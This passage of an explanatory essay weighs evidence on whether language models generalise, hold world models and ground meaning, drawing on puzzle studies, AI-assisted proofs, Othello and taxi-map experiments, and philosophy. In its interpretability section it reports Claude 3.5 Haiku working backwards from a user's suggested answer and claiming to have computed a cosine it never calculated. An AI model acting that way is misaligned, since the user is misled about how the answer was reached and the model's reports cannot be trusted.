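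This demonstration covers only a handful of runs, but it is interesting because o4-mini's second plan depended on the consequences of its first. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure what a model can do without outside help. They compare this to a maths exam where the teacher bans integration software because she already knows the answers and wants to test the student's understanding. Their reply is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, where the code is well known. It is weaker for the 20-pair crossing, because the interpreter's output showed o4-mini that its plan had failed but not what to do instead.

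Sébastien Bubeck replied that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem. If careful tests confirmed this, it would settle the matter for current systems. He told Quanta Magazine that it would be interesting to revisit the results, but didn't report having done so. Kambhampati accepts that newer models get further before they fail, though unevenly, but he doubts that they usually learn the underlying algorithm. Solving larger puzzles wouldn't show who is right. As the right-hand column of the table shows, cutting the error rate to a tenth would take a model from failing nearly always at 12 discs to succeeding two times out of three, whether it had learned the general procedure or just got better at imitating it. It would be more informative to measure whether accuracy on each move stays the same as the puzzle grows, which it didn't in the 2025 models.

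### Models that have seen nothing but letter strings

The Apple researchers could only guess what their models had trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew every example the models had seen.

The task was to transform short strings of letters and write out the steps. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns BIRD into OVEQ. Another shifts the letters' positions, which can turn BIRD into IRDB. The researchers trained a model on some combinations of operations, then changed the test problems in one way at a time. They tried new combinations of operations or letters, longer and shorter strings or chains of steps, and small changes to the prompt's format.

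The models were almost perfect on combinations from training but mostly failed on new ones, even though the steps they wrote still looked right. When the length changed, they tended to add or drop letters to match the length of their training examples. A little extra training on the new cases quickly fixed the failures, which the researchers took as evidence that the models had learned more patterns, not a general method. They concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage that disappears outside the training distribution.

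The conclusion is well supported for these small models, because the experimenters controlled all the data, but it's less clear whether it applies to larger ones. A network trained on only two operations, always in the same few combinations, sees nothing in its data to show that operations can be combined freely. A large model has seen millions of procedures combined in different ways, in code, recipes, legal arguments and proofs, and learning something general about following steps might well be the most efficient way to predict all that text. The experiment shows that writing out steps doesn't make a model generalize when its training data is too narrow to teach it to. Experiments on larger models are needed to find out whether richer data can.

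The study also shows that "training distribution" can be hard to define. With two operations, anyone can list what lies outside it, but no one can draw the boundary in advance for a model trained on much of the internet. Critics may be tempted to draw it afterwards around whatever the model got right, which makes the claim that models fail outside their distribution true by definition. To avoid that, a critic has to say beforehand which problems count as unfamiliar.

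### The right answer by a shortcut

A model may also do well on a test of generalisation without generalising in the intended way. Quanta Magazine describes a Santa Fe Institute study by Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues in which reasoning models did very well on carefully designed visual analogy puzzles but often relied on "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

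Suppose the rule is to delete the object that lies behind the others. In all the examples, that object also covers the fewest squares. A solver who deletes the colour with the fewest squares will get full marks on grids like these, but will fail when the object at the back is large. The score doesn't show which rule a solver used, so Mitchell's team also asked for the rule in words. The models' stated rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did, even when the models' answers were about as accurate.

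The study is limited because a model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer. Accuracy could also understate how well the models recognised the ideas behind the puzzles. When the team presented the puzzles as images instead of text, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but many of their stated rules were still right. In those cases, the models seem to have recognised the idea but failed to carry it out on the grid, much as the models in Apple's study failed to carry out an algorithm they could have written down.

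Shortcuts matter most when real use differs from the test. A model that diagnoses pneumonia from the type of scanner will do well in the hospital where it trained, as long as the sickest patients keep going to the same machine. But shortcuts don't help much with a problem that has no answer key and no similar problems to learn a trick from, so the mathematics of 2026 is an important test.

### New results in mathematics

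Nobody can have leaked the answers to open problems in mathematics. When OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem in May, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treated the result as an existence proof that AI can make a highly significant contribution to mathematical research. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century. OpenAI told the model in its prompt not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

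Others soon used much the same method. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026), Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, describes it with some sadness. A mathematician pastes in an open problem, perhaps with the text of a relevant paper, adds a few words of encouragement that contain no mathematics, and waits an hour or two. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who used another AI system on dozens of problems, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that encouragement seemed to help there too, and that nobody knows why.

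Apple found that the 2025 models wrote less when a puzzle got too hard for them. If telling a model to persist makes it succeed, then at least part of that decline was probably a habit from training and not a limit on what the network could do. This would fit Bubeck's remark about a quirk of training, though no one has shown that the two effects have the same cause.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that, by December, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and mathematicians had not resolved more than four in any earlier year. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the common suspicion that AI is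 mostly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture about all objects of some kind, so a program can search for one by trying millions of candidates without understanding any of them. Some of the summer's results were of this type, and The Algorithmic Bridge mentions disproofs of the 30-year-old Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture.

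### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the real count can differ from that estimate. In technical terms, it is the claim that certain points where a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one line.

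In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

The full proof came on 20 November from a collaboration between Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and Claude, and took more than one prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to a setting where they might do the same for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov used to settle an analogous problem. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity,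 roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge expected that proposal alone to astonish other mathematicians.

His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related determinant result, to 16 November. That makes it hard to say what changed after August. Claude may have improved, Alpöge's guidance may have been decisive, or the October result may have supplied a missing idea.

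The proof arrived with no paper. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, Alpöge released it only as code for the proof checker Lean, about 17 million lines of it. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof a day later. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) lists the four checks, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed the week before for any proof that an AI writes:

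- The code must prove the right statement. Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts had examined many times.
- All of it must compile. Dozens of people reported that it did, on machines with about 100 gigabytes of memory.
- Nothing in the 17 million lines may quietly change a definition or add an assumption. Two separate tools compared the theorem with a clean copy of the statement.
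- A bug in Lean itself must not be responsible. Volunteers exported the proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran it through independently written checkers, one of which took less than 28 minutes.

These checks establish that the theorem is true. The proof would have passed them however it was found, so they don't show how Claude and Alpöge found it.

### What can a new proof show about the process?

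A new proof rules out that the model remembered the whole answer. It doesn't rule out generate-and-check, in which a system produces many candidates, tests each one and keeps whatever passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 attempts and more than 99% in 5,000. Someone who sees only the successful attempt may think it came from insight.

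Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works largely this way. A language model writes variations on a program, an evaluator scores what each one produces, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have found any one of these improvements with a few months' work. The system as a whole produced the new solutions, and the scoring contributed a large part of that success.

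But a checker can only select from what the generator produces. If a proof takes 100 steps and there are 10 plausible moves at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many for a generator choosing at random to find a proof, however good the checker. Lean narrows the search only partly, because it rejects steps that don't follow but accepts valid steps that lead nowhere. A system that finds a proof in a feasible number of attempts must therefore be generating steps that tend to lead towards one. To do that on a problem no one has solved, it needs some ability to judge which directions are promising.

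The cost of the results supports this. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI as saying that an internal version of its Astra model solved ten long-standing problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. That averages about $200 a problem, which is enough for a lot of text but far too little for an exhaustive search. However, the figure leaves out the cost of the problems the model failed to solve.

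Kambhampati could attribute that sense of direction to approximate retrieval. The Riemann proof gives him some support, since it grew out of Stepanov's argument. But the hard part was finding a substitute for the part of Stepanov's argument that didn't fit, and retrieval alone doesn't easily explain that.

Error rates give a separate reason to think that more is happening than fluent continuation. If a system made just one mistake per million lines and never corrected any, its chance of writing 17 million correct lines would be about e⁻¹⁷, or one in 24 million, so something must have caught errors along the way. For the Riemann proof, Lean could do that at every step, so the proof is weak evidence of how well Claude notices its own mistakes. The unit distance result is more informative because Bubeck says that the model worked without Lean. Either it corrected itself as it went or it made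 very few errors, and both are hard to reconcile with models breaking the rules of a river crossing puzzle at the fourth move.

The two systems are more than a year apart, which probably explains most of the gap in their results. The rest may come from the difference between a new problem and an unfamiliar kind of problem. An open conjecture has no known answer, but the form of a proof is familiar to these models because they have read a vast number of proofs and companies train them heavily on mathematics. Long, error-free lists of disc moves are much rarer in the training data. So the mathematical results refute the claim that the models can solve only problems whose solutions they have seen, but not the weaker claim that their reliability depends on how well training covered that type of work.

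### The missing failures

The successes are also a selected sample. In a discussion on Understanding AI after OpenAI's ten results, a commenter guessed that the company's model had solved between 1% and 5% of the conjectures it had tried. The commenter also noted that AI systems had by then solved only 3 of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's collection, mostly the less interesting ones. Both figures date from before the autumn. Noam Brown of OpenAI had mentioned the Millennium Prize Problems among the failures, and one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved three months later.

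In its largest release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers by one of its models, covering 372 open problems. Grossman (2026) reports in *Mathslopapocalypse* that the company withdrew three of the papers and revised 14 more within a day. Those 17 are only about 2% of the total, but experts had barely begun to read the papers. The withdrawn ones presumably looked as much like mathematics as the others, so readers could tell them apart only by checking them.

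A correct proof is impressive even if the model fails on most other problems, just as a mathematician who solved one famous problem in fifty would be considered great. But the failure rate matters for judging brittleness, which is how often a system goes wrong when conditions change. A list of successes can't measure that because it leaves out the failures. A model could prove a theorem that had defeated everyone for a century and still be a bad choice for a task where it has to be right every time and no program checks its answers.

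## Is there a model of the world behind the words?

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus say language models are unreliable in this way because they lack a usable world model. LeCun's 2022 design for an autonomous machine puts such a model at its centre. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the model should fill in what the machine can't observe about the present and predict the results of imagined sequences of actions. LeCun doubts that training on text will produce such a model.

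In *Statistics versus Understanding*, Marcus complains that generative AI relies more on statistics than on understanding. One of his examples is an image generator that tends to draw a watch's hands at 10:10, even when the user asks for another time, because it has learned from watch advertisements, which usually show that time. It has learned what pictures of watches look like but not how the hands relate to the time. Marcus has also pointed out that language models can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves.

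Other researchers say they have found world models inside such networks, but they often mean something more modest. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the term. In studies of the inner workings of networks, a world model is a representation from which the present state can be reconstructed, such as the position of every piece on a board. In planning research, a world model predicts the next state after an action. LeCun wants the second kind, while most of the experiments look for the first.

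### Finding a board inside a network

The best-known early evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter much of the board.

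Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Researchers then trained probes on its internal activity, which could recover the contents of every square. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use, so they also altered the activity until it represented a different board, such as one with a single disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves in its input hadn't changed.

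One objection was that the network might store only the moves, and that these probes were complex enough to work out the board from them. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely answered this by using linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the network's activity. They worked if they classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. That makes sense, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. The researchers could also change the network's moves by adding a vector to its activity.

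Othello-GPT therefore shows that a network trained to predict sequences can learn more than which symbols tend to follow which. It doesn't show that a large language model has a similar internal model of kitchens or hospitals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study closer to ordinary knowledge, in which Gurnee and Tegmark read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical figures from the activity of the language model Llama-2. But a city's location doesn't change during a conversation, so a model can store it without being able to keep track of things that move.

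### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that a network can pass the usual tests even when its internal map is faulty. They trained transformers on directions through Manhattan, which in their data had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each example gave a start and a destination, followed by compass directions such as east or north. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route on 97% of new trips. A probe identified the current intersection from that transformer's internal activity 91% of the time.

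Their main test checks whether a network allows the same onward routes from a corner regardless of how a taxi got there. Suppose two taxis start at the same place and have the same destination. One goes a block east and then a block north, while the other goes north and then east, so both reach the same corner. Any sequence of turns now open to one taxi must also be open to the other. If the network allows "west, then south" after one route but not after the other, it is treating one corner as two different places.

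The researchers also checked that the network could tell different corners apart. If two corners are different, some sequence of turns must be possible from one and impossible from the other. They trained networks on three kinds of route, including one set in which they varied the street lengths slightly to imitate traffic. The true map scores 1 on every measure:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same corner, same continuations | Share of real differences between corners found |
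|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first column of scores looks perfect because it only measures whether single turns are legal, which is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

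The faulty maps led to failed trips when the researchers added detours, sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one but always leaving a way to reach the destination. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the network trained on shortest routes completed only about two thirds of its trips, compared with 99% without detours. When the chance was 10%, it completed fewer than one in ten.

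*How smart is machine intelligence?*, by Brodsky, reports an interview for IBM in which Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, explained why good directions are so misleading. Rambachan finds it hard to imagine a person who could navigate New York like this without understanding the map. The article calls the networks large language models, but they had trained only on directions.

The network trained on random walks handled detours well, though accounts of the study often leave this out. It completed nearly every trip when the chance of a detour was 10%, and about three quarters when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns at random. Its 91 million training examples included many indirect routes, whereas the 2.9 million shortest routes used to train another network included no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The researchers found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained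 on synthetic games kept making legal moves after forced moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Much of the failure therefore came from the training data rather than from learning by prediction itself.

The random-walk network still didn't have a proper map. When the researchers reconstructed the city from the network's directions, they got streets at impossible angles and streets that would have to pass over others. Random mistakes couldn't explain this, because adding errors to the true directions at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

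Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on a puzzle about which of three people sits in which seat. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" describes the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on this consistency test. The eight models tested scored between 0.08 and 0.53, and all of them predate the reasoning models discussed above.

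### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the planets accurately would discover gravity. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further on some examples of the force acting on a planet and asked it for the rest. Newton's law gives that force as

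F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The network's force predictions were badly wrong, though it should have needed few examples if it had already learned the law of gravity. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the predictions, and it found a different one for each sample of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

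They compare the network to Johannes Kepler, who described the planets' orbits as ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them. This comparison also makes the result less damaging than it sounds, because Craik counted Lord Kelvin's tide predictor as a model even though it contained nothing about the moon's gravity. By Craik's standard, the transformer had a model of the planets' paths, which let it answer questions about their positions but not about the forces acting on them.

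*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the failure depended on the setup of the task. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary labels, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were no more alike than two distant ones. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it began to represent forces.

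The physics explains why the shorter view helped. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions supply everything except a, so the network has to work out the pull of gravity. If it can see a long stretch of the orbit, it can simply continue the curve. Transformers can therefore learn Newton's physics from orbits, but these researchers knew the answer and chose conditions that favoured it. Nobody can do that for everything a language model reads about.

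The 2025 study also included a small test of three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet, ten of them labeled with a number, and had to predict the numbers for the rest. The numbers were forces, but the models weren't told this. Most of the predictions were poor.

Yet the problem was solvable. In one prompt, the planet was at (−26.06, −7.01), which makes r² about 728, and the number was about 0.0000291. Multiplying r² by that number gives about 0.0212. Under an inverse-square law, this product stays the same along the orbit, so at the last position, where r² is about 657, the answer should be 0.0212 / 657, or about 0.0000323. All three models can state Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied, or made mistakes in a long series of calculations.

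### Tracing the steps inside Claude

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which, unlike the taxi and orbit networks, was trained on sentences. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how these features affected one another on a particular prompt. To test the resulting diagram, they suppressed or swapped features in the original network and checked whether its output changed as expected.

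When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model had used the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

The researchers also asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". A word the model hadn't yet written therefore affected the words leading up to it, which is a simple form of look-ahead.

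In another case, a user asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model couldn't calculate that cosine internally. It worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5, and then wrote that the cosine was 0.8 as though it had calculated it. Its internal steps made sense, but they were directed at reaching the user's answer.

All three cases are hard to explain if the model has learned only which words tend to follow which. But none of them required it to track a changing situation, so they are only indirect evidence about world models. The method also gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so the cases show what the model can do internally but not how often it does it.

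### A theorem about capable agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind approached the question from the other direction, asking what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about an agent that receives goals and chooses actions. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other
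- the agent sees the whole state, and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history
- for every goal with up to n stages, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the allowed failure rate.

If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, anyone who can observe the agent's choices for enough different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

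|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an action that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals with 51 stages, and at most 0.03 if it can handle goals with 501. An agent that can handle goals with more stages must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. For example, a button might open a door with some unknown probability. The agent can aim either for the door to open at most 30 times in 100 presses or for it to open more than 30 times, and each aim requires a different first action. A competent agent will pick the more likely outcome, so its first action shows whether the probability is above or below roughly 30%. Repeating this with other thresholds narrows down the probability.

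The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. The theorem also requires the agent to see everything, which a doctor or a negotiator never can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the argument to agents with a limited view.

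Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices contain a world model, but they say this doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't establish whether any language model is capable enough to meet its conditions. The river crossing failures suggest that the leading models in 2025 weren't, at least for that kind of task. However, when Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on an agent in a small artificial environment with 20 states, they could recover a fairly accurate model from the agent's choices even though it failed completely at some goals.

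### A map with gaps in it

The theorem is also consistent with a world model that is accurate in some places and missing in others. An imperfect agent doesn't need to know about rare events, because ignoring them hardly affects its success.

Vafa and colleagues found something like this in 2025, when they trained Othello networks further to report the board. The reported boards often contained errors but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The researchers wrote that the networks had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move. Some of what the networks had learned was useful for other tasks, though. A transformer trained to judge which colour had more discs on the board reached 95.6% accuracy if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% if it hadn't.

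Someone who knows London only from the Underground has a partial model of this sort. She can plan a journey and find another route if a line closes, so she has learned more than a list of trips. But she may change trains twice to reach a station five minutes' walk away, because her map leaves out the streets.

The evidence so far best fits a patchy model of the world. Unlike mere word statistics, the good parts of such a model can be used to predict what would happen if something changed. Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted, just as flipping a real disc would change the legal ones. But the model is incomplete, and success on ordinary problems doesn't show where the gaps are, so Marcus's demand for reliability still applies.

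As with the boundary of the training distribution, though, researchers have to say in advance where the gaps will be, or the idea will fit any result. The taxi results suggest that the gaps lie in situations the training data rarely covers and that they shrink when the data is more varied. Researchers can check both claims in new cases.

### Does the written reasoning use a model of the situation?

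Most of these studies don't involve a chain of thought, so they can't show whether a reasoning model uses its world model when it deliberates. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, looked for signs of this in what R1 wrote when asked to draw objects and simple physical events using text characters. R1 identified the important parts but failed to put them together properly, and it didn't steadily improve its drawings from one draft to the next. It also relied heavily on mathematics and symbols where a person would probably imagine the scene.

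Drawing with text characters is an awkward test, since a person would also struggle to type a picture without seeing the page. A fairer test presents the same situation in two ways. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models small mazes either as a list of connected squares or as a grid of characters showing the walls. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the 5 × 5 mazes from the list but only 34% from the grid. A model that could read both formats and turned them into the same internal map should have done about equally well on each. But the model may have had trouble reading the grid, so the gap doesn't prove that it had no map.

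Studies of internal activity are more encouraging. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that language models keep and update internal states while writing a chain of thought, even when some of the written steps are missing or wrong. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes have found correct representations of a situation in models whose final output was biased or wrong. But *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that internal activity during a chain of thought mostly supports the next small step and contains little of an overall plan.

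*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests the connection most directly. It asked two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, to move files without touching any that were locked. The models saw at the start which files were locked. Later messages announced that a file's lock had switched, but not whether the file was now locked. The models could always work this out from the messages, since a file that started locked and switched once is open.

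Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file without written reasoning, and in about 2% with it. Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the model directly, before it reasoned, whether each file was locked. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 for files that hadn't switched since their state was last shown. It scored 0.28 for files whose last shown state was out of date, which means it tended to give the old state. Its own reasoning raised this score to 0.77. Probes of its internal activity also became much less reliable after a switch.

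The researchers then swapped the reasoning between 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. When Qwen3-8B received reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 45 cases where the file was unlocked and in 43 where it was locked. The reasoning almost entirely determined the action, even when the messages in the prompt contradicted it. Meaningless filler of the same length didn't help the model follow the rule. An accurate table of the locks didn't help as much as the model's own reasoning, which suggests that the model used its reasoning to work out what it was allowed to do as well as to track the locks.

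In this task, then, the written reasoning helped considerably to keep a model of the situation up to date, rather than simply reporting an accurate one inside the network. This fits Craik's account, which allowed written symbols to be part of a model. Asking whether there is a world model behind the words may therefore overlook the part of the model that the written reasoning contains. But Qwen3.5-9B's answers about out-of-date files stayed near chance with or without reasoning, and both networks are far smaller than the leading ones, which may keep track of much more internally.

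Researchers can also train a model to use its predictions when it reasons. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes Dyna-Think, a method in which a model writes out what each possible action would lead to before choosing one. Its successor, Dyna-Mind, carries out the model's imagined plan in the real environment and shows the model what happened, so it can correct its predictions. Models that predicted more accurately also completed more tasks, as one would expect if they acted on their predictions. But a generally better model might improve at both without using its predictions to choose actions.

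## Can a system trained on text think about the world at all?

Suppose someone spills ink on a sheet of paper, and by chance the lines match the streets of Lisbon. A visitor could use it as a map, but the ink isn't about Lisbon. A sceptic can raise the same doubt about the world models inside neural networks. For example, Othello-GPT's internal activity matches the discs on a board, but it may not represent them. If nothing in a reasoning model is about anything, the model can't weigh the consequences of an action, because none of its symbols stand for those consequences.

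### A dictionary in an unknown language

In 1990, when most AI programs manipulated symbols by explicit rules, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. He imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings, never to the things they name. Human readers can interpret the symbols, but then the readers supply the meaning.

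*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains why the grounding problem seems to apply to language models too. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. But relating tokens to one another in this way doesn't by itself connect them to anything in the world.

Harnad's solution relies on the senses. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he says that a word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the thing it names. Most words don't need direct grounding. Someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn "zebra" from a definition, and he reports that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary. A language model has no directly grounded words, so in his view its words mean something only to its users.

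Text carries some information about the world because the relations between words partly match the relations between things. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their RGB codes, the numbers a screen uses to mix red, green and blue. GPT-3 then did well at producing codes for other colour names. It had evidently already learned roughly how the colours relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to match their names to the codes.

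This suggests that a system that has learned enough from text might need very few direct links to the world. It doesn't refute Harnad, since the examples had to come from outside. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written, the relations between words would stay the same, so a model trained on those texts couldn't detect the swap.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known version of the argument as applied to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering both speakers itself.

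Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail once a castaway asked about something practical, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Because language models now often answer such questions plausibly, Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing, because it doesn't know that the word "coconut" has anything to do with coconuts.

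The change makes the argument harder to refute but less informative. The original version included a prediction about what a text-only system couldn't do, and that prediction has held up poorly. The new version is compatible with any behaviour, so it depends entirely on the reader's intuition about the octopus.

The octopus also never finds out whether its advice works. If the castaways built its catapult and telegraphed back that the coconut had landed in the sea, the octopus could change its advice until the coconuts reached the other island. Its messages would then depend on how real coconuts fly, even though it still received only signals, so it would be much less obvious that they were about nothing.

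### Words that come with a history

Both arguments assume that a word gets its connection to the world from something in the speaker, such as experience or skill. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reject that assumption in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, drawing on work by the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam.

They compare ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" while crawling through sand with a logic student named Luke, who texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. All Luke knows about Peano comes from one mistaken sentence, so the description he associates with the name fits Gödel. When Luke uses the name, it still refers to Peano because he learned it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

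Putnam made a similar point about trees. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they point at an elm and call it a beech, they are wrong. Their word "beech" means beeches because they defer to people who can tell the difference.

On this view, every word in a language model's training data already has a history of use, so the data is more than bare form. A model that learned "Peano" from the same sentence as Luke could refer to the same man he does. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that it does. That depends on whether the model counts as a member of the language community, which may require at least an implicit intention, like a small child's, to use words as others do.

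They end with an imagined man called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is human and can be bored or frightened, and when he writes "Get me out of here!" we assume he wants to get out. We may accept that his words refer to things because he has these feelings and desires, not because of how he learned the words.

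The argument about Luke is convincing, but it does little to defend AI deliberation. Luke can refer to Peano and still have nothing useful to think about him. If reference is this easy, a model's words can be about the world even if the model reasons about it very badly.

### Can training give a state the job of tracking a fact?

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a case about the model's internal states as well as its words. They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding:

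| Kind | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it stands for |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the sights, sounds or movements represented in the same system |
| Relational | A word and other words |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what they are talking about |
| Epistemic | A word and the facts in a store of knowledge |

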